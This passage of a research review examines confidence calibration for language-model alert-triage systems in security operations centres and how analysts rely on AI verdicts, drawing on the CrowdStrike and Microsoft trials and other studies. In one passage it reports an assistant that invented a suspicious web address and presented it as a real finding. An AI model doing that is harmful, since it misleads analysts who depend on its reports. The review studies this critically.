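The same effect appears in other tasks. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models answer exam questions both directly and after reasoning. Reasoning raised the probability the models gave their chosen option, and did so more for wrong answers than for right ones. ECE increased for five of the seven models, and for all seven on questions where the model chose the same option both ways.

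In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested the cause in a model that answers questions about images. They blanked out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning, then recalculated the answer's probability. The table shows how well that probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

| Condition | Ranking score |
|---|---|
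| No reasoning | 0.50 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Reasoning with the answer blanked out | 0.48 |
| Reasoning with random words blanked out | 0.21 |

Some methods avoid the problem without a second model. Welch and colleagues found that agreement among ten runs remained a useful signal after reasoning. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) got a lower ECE on mathematics questions by averaging probabilities over the whole response than by using only those for the final answer. Khanna and colleagues did not compare their calibrator with either method.

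### Training the calibrator

The calibrator started as another copy of Nemotron-3-Nano. Khanna and colleagues ran the classifier four times on each training detection and used the analysts' labels to mark each verdict right or wrong. The calibrator learned to read the detection, the reasoning and the verdict, and to answer "correct" or "incorrect". Its estimate that the verdict is right is

*p* = probability of "correct" / (probability of "correct" + probability of "incorrect").

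The team then used the validation data to choose the lowest thresholds that met the analysts' precision standards, which required 98% of closed detections to be benign and 99% of prioritised ones to be malicious. They chose the lowest because a lower threshold gives higher recall, which for closing is the share of all benign detections that the system closes.

Without training, the calibrator was useless. The base model's figures clustered near 0.73, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, whichever detection it was judging. As with the models that always state 0.9, no threshold could usefully separate right verdicts from wrong ones. A threshold just below the cluster would let through almost every benign verdict, including too many wrong ones, and a threshold just above it would let through almost none. No detections cleared the 98% standard, so recall was zero.

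Even the trained calibrator's figure may not be a true probability. The calibrator was trained on equal numbers of what appear to be right and wrong verdicts, but the classifier was right 82.6% of the time in the test week. A calibrator that had learned the balanced data perfectly would give 0.5 to verdicts that were right about 83% of the time in practice. This does not affect thresholds chosen on validation data, but it could mislead an analyst who reads the figure. Khanna and colleagues report neither ECE nor a Brier score, so the study does not show whether the figures are calibrated.

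### The headline gain and the loss of precision

The baseline was the same base model, trained to write only a label. Because it wrote no reasoning before the label, the label's probability could serve as its confidence. The high and medium settings had precision targets of 98% and 95% on benign detections.

| System and setting | Precision, validation | Precision, test week | Recall, test week |
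|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, high | 98.9% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Reasoning and calibrator, high | 98.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |
| Baseline, medium | 95.7% | 89.2% | 75.6% |
| Reasoning and calibrator, medium | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.0% |

The main result is that recall at the high setting rose from 21.8% to 64.8%. But the new system no longer met the analysts' standard in the test week. Of every 1,000 detections it closed, 92 were malicious (90.8% precision), compared with 17 for the baseline and the 20 that the analysts would accept. Khanna and colleagues report this drop in precision and recommend monitoring and periodic recalibration. CrowdStrike's own summary, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, presents the gain as recall at 98% precision and omits the 90.8% figure.

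The baseline's medium setting is a fairer comparison. It had slightly lower precision (89.2%) than the baseline's stricter setting but much higher recall (75.6%), and it beat the new system on both measures. The study does not report the new system's recall in the test week at a threshold strict enough to reach 98% precision. That recall could still be well above 21.8%.

Khanna and colleagues attribute the drop to a 4.4-point fall in the classifier's accuracy between the two periods and conclude that the calibrator is more sensitive to such changes than the baseline. But the baseline's medium setting lost 6.5 points of precision, nearly as much as the new system's high setting, which lost 7.2. The baseline's high setting may have held up because it closed only the easiest detections.

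The results for the general-purpose models imply that about 39% of the detections in the 1,000-detection sample were benign. With that mix, 10,000 detections would give roughly these results:

| System and setting | Benign detections closed | Malicious detections closed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, high | 850 | 15 |
| Reasoning and calibrator, high | 2,530 | 260 |
| Baseline, medium | 2,950 | 360 |

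At the high setting, the new system would close about 1,900 more detections than the baseline, including about 240 more malicious ones. At an hour per detection, that saves about eight hours of work for each additional malicious detection closed. This is worthwhile only if the average harm from closing a malicious detection is less than the value of those eight hours. Some of these mistakes may do little harm, because the security software had already stopped the program or another detection exposes the same attack.

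These precision figures also depend on the unusually high share of malicious detections. The new system closed about 65% of the benign detections and 4% of the malicious ones. If only 1% of alerts were attacks and those rates stayed the same, its precision would exceed 99.9%, but it would still close 4% of the attack alerts.

### Better results on malicious detections

The evidence for a gain on malicious detections is stronger. At the high setting, the new system found 53.0% of them with 98.9% precision, almost exactly what the analysts required, while the baseline found 34.7% with 98.3% precision. At its medium setting, the baseline found 45.7% with 98.1% precision. That reduces the gain from 18.3 points to 7.3, but the new system was still better on both measures. Mistakes also matter less here, since a harmless detection at the front of the queue only takes up some of an analyst's time.

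Khanna and colleagues credit the gain to the calibrator's access to the reasoning. They did not test a calibrator given only the detection and the verdict, so the benefit of the reasoning is uncertain. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this benefit from tests on exam questions. Its calibrators predicted correctness better when given a model's full response than when given only the question and the chosen answer.

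The same study found that models have little advantage over other models in detecting their own mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama-3-70B at judging Llama's answers, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself. A SOC could therefore train an open model to judge a commercial model's verdicts.

Xiao and colleagues found that training on past results greatly improved calibration. They trained calibrators on about 10,000 graded answers and tested them on exam answers from Llama-3.1-8B. An untrained model that stated a percentage had an ECE of 0.160 and an AUROC of 0.81. A calibrator trained on Llama's own record had an ECE of 0.017 and an AUROC of 0.86, and one trained on the records of eight models had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.89.

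### Correcting the figures with a formula

A SOC that cannot train a second model can still correct its existing confidence figures. It needs past verdicts with their confidence figures and labels, and a formula that maps each figure to a corrected one. The two common formulas use the log odds of the confidence *c*, which is the natural logarithm of *c*/(1 − *c*).

- **Temperature scaling** divides the log odds by a number *T*. A *T* above 1 moves every figure towards 0.5.
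- **Platt scaling** multiplies the log odds by a number *a* and adds a number *b*, so it can also shift every figure up or down.

Suppose a model's verdicts with 0.9 confidence are right only 40% of the time. The log odds of 0.9 are 2.2. Temperature scaling divides them by a positive *T*, which leaves a positive number, so it cannot lower the confidence below 0.5. Platt scaling with *a* = 1 and *b* = −2.6 gives log odds of −0.4, a confidence of 0.40.

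*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports this limit in 8 of 22 combinations of model and question set. One small model answered 22% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, and its ECE was 0.63 before correction, 0.28 after temperature scaling and 0.06 after Platt scaling. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence on factual questions from 0.57 to 0.30, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.01. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also reports that temperature scaling was generally ineffective, and notes that it is the special case of Platt scaling where *b* = 0.

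As long as *a* is positive, both formulas preserve the order of the confidence figures, so they leave the AUROC unchanged and don't help to find the mistakes. On science questions, Platt scaling cut the ECE of Gemma3-1B from 0.69 to 0.03, but the model's AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. Correcting the figures lets a SOC compare them with a threshold based on costs, but it doesn't increase the number of alerts the SOC can close at a given precision.

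### Recalibrating on recent labels

A correction can stop working when the alerts change. Shen describes a method that uses labelled cases to guarantee a maximum error rate, but the guarantee assumes that later cases resemble the labelled ones. Even under that assumption, 200 labelled questions were enough to guarantee an error rate below 20% for only 3 of the 22 combinations, and below 10% for none. Khanna and colleagues had far more labels, but their threshold still missed its target the following week. More labels from the same two weeks would probably not have prevented this.

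Recent labels are more useful, and a SOC may not need many. Ma and colleagues found that isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a two-parameter formula, often worked with as few as 50 labelled answers. Corrections fitted on one set of questions worked better on some other sets than on others. Xiao and colleagues moved a calibrator to a new question set and restored its calibration with labels for 5% of the set, or roughly 700 answers.

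A SOC could notice a drop like the one in the CrowdStrike test by reviewing a random 100 of its closed detections each week and raising an alarm whenever at least five turned out to be malicious. At a true precision of 98%, the alarm would go off by chance in about one week in 20, compared with about 19 weeks in 20 at 90.8%. Each weekly review would take about 100 hours at CrowdStrike's rate of an hour per detection, a small part of the time saved by closing thousands.

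### An earlier example from cloud incidents

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, combined a separate judge with a fitted correction. Their task was to find the causes of failures in cloud services, where even GPT-4 named the right cause only 43% of the time. For each proposed cause, GPT-4 read similar past incidents and gave two scores:

1. whether those incidents contained enough evidence to judge the current one
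2. how plausible the proposed cause was in light of them

The researchers then used 2,000 incidents with known causes to fit a mapping from the two scores to a confidence, and tested it on 3,000 others. For causes proposed by GPT-4, the results were:

| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| Plausibility score only, no fitting | 0.261 |
| Plausibility score only, fitted | 0.157 |
| Both scores, no fitting | 0.118 |
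| Both scores, fitted | 0.082 |

Adding the evidence score helped more than fitting did. When past incidents offered little evidence, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right ones too low.

The low ECE is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge and the labels may share some errors. GPT-4 also produced most of the labels, by comparing each proposed cause with the real one. People checked the GPT-4 causes that had confidence figures between 0.8 and 1.0 and rated 86% of them clearly or very similar to the real cause. The main results do not include an AUROC, which would measure how well the confidence figures separate right causes from wrong ones.

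### Training data for a calibrator of single reasons

Khanna and colleagues could label more than 1.5 million verdicts automatically because an analyst had already labelled each detection. Those labels don't show which reasons are right, so a calibrator trained on them would learn whether a reason tends to appear beside a correct verdict. In the travelling employee's case, it would give "the account has never used this device before" a low confidence figure if the verdict was "malicious", even though the statement is true.

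A calibrator for reasons would need examples with these parts:

- the alert and all the evidence the model had seen, including searches that found nothing
- one reason, with the verdict it is meant to support
- a label for whether the statement is true, false or impossible to check
- a separate label for whether it counts for or against an attack

The examples should include true reasons behind wrong verdicts and false reasons behind right ones. Otherwise the calibrator could do well in training by judging only the verdict and giving all its reasons the same figure. All reasons from one alert should go into the same set, either training or test, and the test alerts should be more recent than the training alerts.

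Labelling 10,000 reasons as true or false would cost $75,000 at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid. Database queries could label many simple statements for much less, such as the statement that a device appears in an account's login history. An expert would still need to label inferences about an attacker's aim.

Measuring the strength of a reason requires counts over many alerts instead of labels on single ones. With a collection as large as CrowdStrike's, a SOC could calculate likelihood ratios directly from counts for many facts, and for pairs of facts that may overlap.

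### Agreement with analysts in Stellar Cyber's trials

Vendors often report agreement with analysts instead of calibration, which a single agreement rate does not measure. CrowdStrike reports more than 98% agreement for an earlier triage product. Stellar Cyber announced in 2026 that its product had evaluated 138,475 alerts in 124 days of customer trials and reached the same verdict as analysts 99.7% of the time.

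The number of alerts behind the 99.7% is also unclear. According to the announcement, the product closed 64% of the 138,475 alerts, which would be about 88,600. But according to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour*, it closed 8,047 alerts, or 64% of its verdicts. That implies about 12,600 verdicts, or 9% of the alerts. The announcement also gives the share of alerts escalated as 15%, which fits the smaller total because the product escalated 1,875 alerts.

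The product's default settings could explain part of the gap. According to Stellar Cyber's documentation, the product automatically analyses only cases with a critical severity score, up to a daily limit. Analysts can also see its verdict before they confirm or change it, so some of the agreement may come from analysts accepting the verdict they were shown.

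## How analysts use verdicts, reasons and confidence figures

An accurate confidence figure is useful only if it leads analysts to better decisions, and few experiments have tested this with security analysts. In the largest, from Microsoft, analysts who saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons were much worse at catching the attacks the agent had missed. They knew how reliable the agent was in general, but had no confidence figure for any single email or reason.

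### Microsoft's trial with phishing emails

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that triages emails employees have reported as possible phishing. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 real emails as malicious or not. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- **Control (52 analysts).** The emails came in random order, with no mention of AI.
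- **Aware (56).** The emails that the agent had called malicious came first. Analysts saw each verdict and could open a short explanation of it.
- **Blind (59).** The order was the same as for the aware group, but analysts saw no verdicts or explanations and did not know that an agent had sorted the queue.

The agent had classified all the emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors. Each queue had five attacks, one with a false "benign" verdict, and 20 harmless emails, one with a false "malicious" verdict. The false verdicts had plausible explanations. For example, an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

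Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct. These figures exactly matched the agent's actual accuracy in the queue (4 of 5 and 19 of 20).

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (right) | 12% | 18% |
| Attack | Benign (planted error) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
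| Harmless | Benign (right) | 14% | 35% |

When the agent called an attack benign, analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

The planted false alarms had no clear effect. The aware group accepted 54% of them, and the control group made the same mistake on 48%. The aware group also spent 53% more time on malicious emails, and Bono concludes that these analysts did not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts without checking. But each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the six-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, and a moderate increase in accepted false alarms is still possible. The 29-point difference in missed attacks has a similar margin of error and is far too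 large to be chance.

Some of that difference may come from the order of the emails. The aware group reached the planted miss only after the first five emails, in a long run of harmless ones, while the control group's attacks could appear anywhere. The blind group saw emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, so its results would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts. Bono's breakdown by type of email leaves that group out.

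The planted misses may also be easier to spot than real ones. The agent had originally recognised these attacks, and the control group caught 83% of them. Analysts might miss more of the attacks that the agent misses without tampering, in which case trusting its verdict would cause fewer additional misses.

### Whether trusting the benign verdicts was a mistake

Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. If an email marked "benign" has a 5% chance of being an attack, answering "benign" earns 0.95 points on average and answering "malicious" earns 0.20. "Malicious" has the higher average score only if the chance of an attack is above 20%. An analyst therefore needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 5 to justify overruling the agent's "benign" verdict.

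The error rates give the average score on the 20 emails that the agent called benign:

| | Harmless emails right, of 19 | Chance of catching the attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 12.4 | 83% | 15.7 |
| Aware group | 16.3 | 54% | 18.5 |
| Accepting every benign verdict | 19 | 0% | 19.0 |

By the trial's scoring, the aware group was right to rely on the agent and would have scored slightly higher if it had never questioned a benign verdict. The pay scheme also encouraged reliance on it. Bono ranked analysts on combined speed and accuracy and paid the top tenth $85, compared with $35 for most of the others, so time spent checking could cost an analyst money.

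The best way to use the agent's verdicts depends on how much worse a SOC considers a missed attack than an unnecessary review of a harmless email. If a missed attack is more than about five times as bad, checking as the aware group did is better than accepting every benign verdict. Above about 14 times, the control group's greater caution is better still. At 200 times, the ratio in the earlier threshold example, the aware group relied on the agent far too much.

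The 95% figure applied equally to all 20 benign verdicts, so it could not help an analyst choose which to check. Suppose the agent had given five of those verdicts a confidence of 80% and the other fifteen 100%, with the attack among the five. The average would still be 95%, but the analyst could have concentrated on those five emails. The trial did not test separate figures for each verdict, or figures on the reasons in the agent's explanations.

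Bono concludes instead that analysts should not review the benign verdicts at all. The product already closes those emails automatically. Bono calculates that with a flawless agent and about 12% of emails malicious, analysts who skipped the benign verdicts would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. With the planted errors and 20% of emails malicious, they would find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from skipping the benign emails and 17% from the verdicts and explanations.

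An agent that makes errors would also let some attacks through. In that scenario, analysts caught 70% of attacks, compared with 79% in the control group. Adjusting for experience shrinks the difference to four points, which is not statistically significant. Microsoft sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that customers can let the agent close emails without review.

### Four ways to display a recommendation

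Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared displays that included a confidence for each alert. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students judged 16 simulated alerts each, four with every display. They had to decide whether an alert was a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. The displays added one of the following to an AI recommendation:

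- **Confidence:** bars and shading for how likely the recommendation was to be right.
- **Written reasons:** two or three sentences that led from an observation to a conclusion.
- **Counterfactuals:** statements of what would change the recommendation, for example that the alert would have lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats.
- **Confidence plus reasons:** a confidence bar, with the written reasons one click away.

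| | Confidence | Written reasons | Counterfactuals | Confidence plus reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload score (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first verdict | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy, but adding it to written reasons raised accuracy by 11 points over the reasons alone. This is the best evidence so far that a confidence figure on the verdict can help people judge alerts, but it is weak. Each percentage comes from only 96 answers, half of them from students. Nobody judged alerts without the AI, so confidence alone may have raised accuracy, lowered it or had no effect. Rajhans also does not report how often the AI's recommendations were right, or how participants did when the recommendations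 were wrong, which was the informative part of the Microsoft trial.

Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system. A display that persuaded people to trust wrong recommendations would also raise the score. Rajhans also describes the changed verdicts under the combined display as justified, but the measure counts every change, whether or not it improved the verdict.

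Of the four displays, the counterfactual one may be the most relevant to confidence figures on single reasons. It shows how the recommendation depends on one fact, much like withholding that fact and running the model again. Participants were more accurate with it than with plain reasons, but they took 4.5 seconds longer per alert and found the task considerably harder. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, presents the resulting design advice as preliminary.

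### How people respond to a displayed confidence

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an influential early experiment outside security. In it, 72 online workers predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw a model's confidence in its own prediction, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The underlying probabilities were well calibrated, and participants who saw the figure appropriately trusted the model more when its confidence was high. However, their final predictions did not become more accurate.

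This is probably because the participants had little information that the model lacked, so they had nothing better to use when its confidence was low. An analyst who can find out about a business trip does have such information, so a well-calibrated figure could be more useful in a SOC than it was in this experiment.

The AI's certainty also affects how sure people feel about their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Explaining the verdict or the uncertainty did not change their confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's self-confidence followed the AI's stated confidence and stayed high after the AI was removed. Immediate feedback on their answers weakened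 this effect but did not eliminate it. If this happens in triage, a model that always states 0.9 could make analysts more confident in their verdicts without improving those verdicts.

People can also give an AI too little weight. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) got 37.0% of questions right on their own. They got 49.8% right after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If it did equally well on these questions, they would have scored far higher by copying every answer. The explanations did not improve their accuracy, although their confidence had risen.

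People also sometimes resist AI judgments made with high confidence. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) compared people's ratings of whether a statement was deceptive with an AI's. In the high-accuracy condition, the average gap between the two was 8 points when the AI was undecided and 26 points when it was very confident that the statement was deceptive. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because someone who always gives a middling rating will be further from an extreme one. But the gap was only 15 points when the AI was very confident that a statement was truthful, so people seem to have resisted accusations more. A "malicious" verdict on an employee's account is also a kind of accusation, but Bono's analysts accepted 88% of the agent's correct malicious verdicts on emails.

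### Longer explanations and firmer wording

Reasons can raise people's confidence in an answer even without a confidence figure beside them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The answers came with explanations but no confidence figures. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their estimates further, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

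The models were right on only 50% to 63% of these questions because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models' computed confidence was low. This selection probably made the overestimate larger than it would be in everyday use. It does not explain the effect of length, which the researchers varied separately.

They also varied the opening words of the explanations to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's computed confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. So people can use accurate information about confidence, at least on questions they know little about.

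An escalation record with six reasons may seem more convincing than one with three because it is longer, even if the extra reasons are trivial. An experiment on per-reason figures would therefore have to keep record length constant. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of more text for an effect of the figures.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thought aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer questions. They ended up agreeing with it in nine of 13 cases where it gave a wrong answer. They said that explanations, sources and inconsistencies influenced how far they relied on it. The study was meant to find such influences and is too small to measure them.

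Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, report related behaviour in a simulated SOC. Participants accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive, and began accepting them routinely sooner when most came with high confidence. Those who received misleading advice early on remained sceptical after the advice improved. The findings are plausible, but the paper gives no number of participants and no statistical tests, and some participants were not analysts. The paper also describes everyone seeing the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some of them could have received misleading advice early on.

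### What analysts say they want

In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. The interviewees mostly wanted to see what had happened and what to do next. A percentage alone did not satisfy them. One manager wanted to know how the system had arrived at its figure, for example which logs or past incidents a confidence of 92% was based on.

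The interviewees rarely mentioned using fields for "prediction uncertainty" during triage. One tier 2 analyst would look at the key analysis and the immediate actions first, and leave detailed scores for later. The most senior analysts were more interested in uncertainty estimates and in how the model worked, but only four interviewees were in tier 3. This suggests figures on single reasons might be more useful during an investigation than in the first minute with an alert.

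Participants were also willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and well supported. One analyst argued that extra information that was 60% accurate would still save time about 60% of the time, and that the team would learn from experience to recognise the other cases. In the Microsoft trial, however, analysts who were shown a plausible explanation failed to recognise nearly half of the planted misses.

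Rastogi and colleagues summarise their interviews in a conceptual curve, on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much. They assigned trust scores to what people said in the interviews and did not measure how analysts' decisions changed with the amount of detail.

Other research also finds interest mixed with caution. Banstola and colleagues summarise an analysis of 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mainly wanted help with interpreting technical data and with writing, and made the decisions themselves. In separate interviews, 28 security professionals from 26 organisations said they were concerned about reliability and the need to verify answers. But adoption is going ahead, and *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells such tools, in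 which 39% of respondents used AI in full production.

### What analysts do with a model's uncertainty

Banstola and colleagues compared an AI assistant's draft reports with the final reports on 108 real tickets from six analysts at the university SOC. The analysts reused at least some of the draft text on 91% of tickets, but kept the assistant's verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on 69%. An analyst who pastes a model's reasons into a report may therefore not have accepted its conclusion.

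The assistant expressed its uncertainty in words, which analysts often deleted. They did so in 26 reports, so a later reader would not know that the assistant had been unsure. Of the 40 alerts it called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign, left 12 as uncertain and treated two as malicious.

Analysts made many of these changes using information that the assistant didn't have. Fifteen of the 26 alerts came from one rule, which flags a type of web address that people use to open a tunnel to their own computer. Each alert looked odd by itself, but the analysts knew that students at this university run their own devices and often set up such tunnels. The assistant's uncertainty may have been reasonable given the information it had, and the analysts may have been equally reasonable to overrule it.

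The assistant and the analyst reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets. In all seven, the assistant's verdict was malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Analysts changed none of the assistant's 38 benign verdicts to malicious. This fits the Microsoft trial, where seeing the agent's verdict made analysts much more likely to accept a wrong benign verdict but had no clear effect on whether they accepted a wrong malicious one. But nobody independently established the correct verdicts for these tickets, so all 38 benign verdicts may have been right.

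Analysts responded much more strongly to evidence they could check. At first the assistant reported its lookup results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages behind each lookup. Over the following two months, analysts used the assistant on 105 tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of them. There was no control group and other things changed during the period, but the researchers saw a clear change in analysts' attitude when they added the screenshots.

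This fits what analysts say in interviews. They ask for the evidence behind a conclusion and use it when they get it. It also suggests a limit to how much a confidence figure on a reason can help. The assistant once invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup, and the draft presented it like any other finding. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from. A confidence of 0.6 beside the address might have prompted the analyst to ask sooner, but a link to the source would have answered the question.

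The records show less about how carefully analysts checked the rest. On 91 of the 108 tickets, they sent the assistant no further messages after the first request. They may have checked elsewhere, since they added their own screenshots to 51 reports. The researchers offered the assistant only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced, and less experienced analysts might have questioned it less.

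### Separate figures for separate reasons

A brief search found no experiment in which security analysts judged alerts with and without a confidence figure on each reason. Chowdhury and Tanvir say there are few studies of analysts' decisions even for confidence displays in general.

The closest experiment used medical questions and people without medical jobs. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 participants eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw each answer as a diagram of arguments for and against, with a figure on every argument showing how uncertain the model was. The other groups saw one figure for the whole answer, coloured highlights on uncertain words, or no figures. Everyone could open links or search the web before answering.

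| | No figures | Figure on each argument |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | 31.8% |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 3.96 |

Confidence figures on the AI's arguments made participants less sure of themselves and less likely to check outside sources, but no more accurate. With or without the figures, they accepted about half of the AI's wrong answers. A single figure for the whole answer did not improve accuracy either, and highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often.

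People with a figure on each argument searched the web on 34% of the questions the AI had got wrong and 16% of those it had got right. The group without figures showed no significant difference between the two. The drop in searching therefore seems to have been mainly on questions where a search was least needed. Having the figures still did not lead to better answers, perhaps because the questions were too hard to settle with a search.

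Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the figures as a substitute for outside checks. The diagram alone could have had that effect, since it makes an answer look carefully worked out, but no group saw it without the figures. The model's figures were also often overconfident, so more accurate ones might have worked better. The equivalent risk in a SOC is that an analyst who sees a neat record with a figure beside every reason may be less likely to phone the employee, even though a call could settle the question about the business trip.

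Showing several figures may also distract analysts. Some participants who saw highlighted words called them visual noise. In Rajhans's study, participants were confused when probabilities, reasons and counterfactuals appeared together without clear separation. The analysts Rastogi and colleagues interviewed already skipped detailed scores during triage, and might also skip figures on reasons.

None of these studies measured whether people count related reasons twice, though the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues came close by accident. Every participant saw a table of eight facts about a person, each with the chance that someone with that attribute earned more than $50,000. For one man, the figures included 5 in 10 for his managerial job, 4 in 10 for being married and 3 in 10 for being male. Like the 17% chance of an attack given only an unknown device, each figure is based on a single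 fact. Participants had to combine the figures in their heads, although some of the facts overlap. Because everyone saw the figures, the experiment cannot show whether the figures helped or whether people counted the overlaps twice.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people became more confident on every task after consulting a panel of AI advisers. Agreement among advisers is good evidence only if they do not all share the same mistake, and the reasons in an alert have the same weakness when a single business trip could explain them all.

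An experiment with analysts could test both points. All the analysts would see the same alerts, verdicts, verdict confidence and reasons, but only half would see confidence figures for the reasons. Some alerts would come in two versions, one listing the unknown device and the new country as separate reasons and the other combining them into one. If analysts judged an attack more likely when the two were separate, they would be counting the shared evidence twice.

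The experiment would also need both planted misses and planted false alarms, and more analysts than the Microsoft trial (Bono), which had between 52 and 59 in each group. If confidence figures on reasons reduced the share of planted misses that analysts overlook from 46% to 30%, an experiment with one planted miss per analyst would need about 140 analysts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Planting several misses in each queue would reduce the number of analysts needed, but with too many, analysts would learn to distrust the model.
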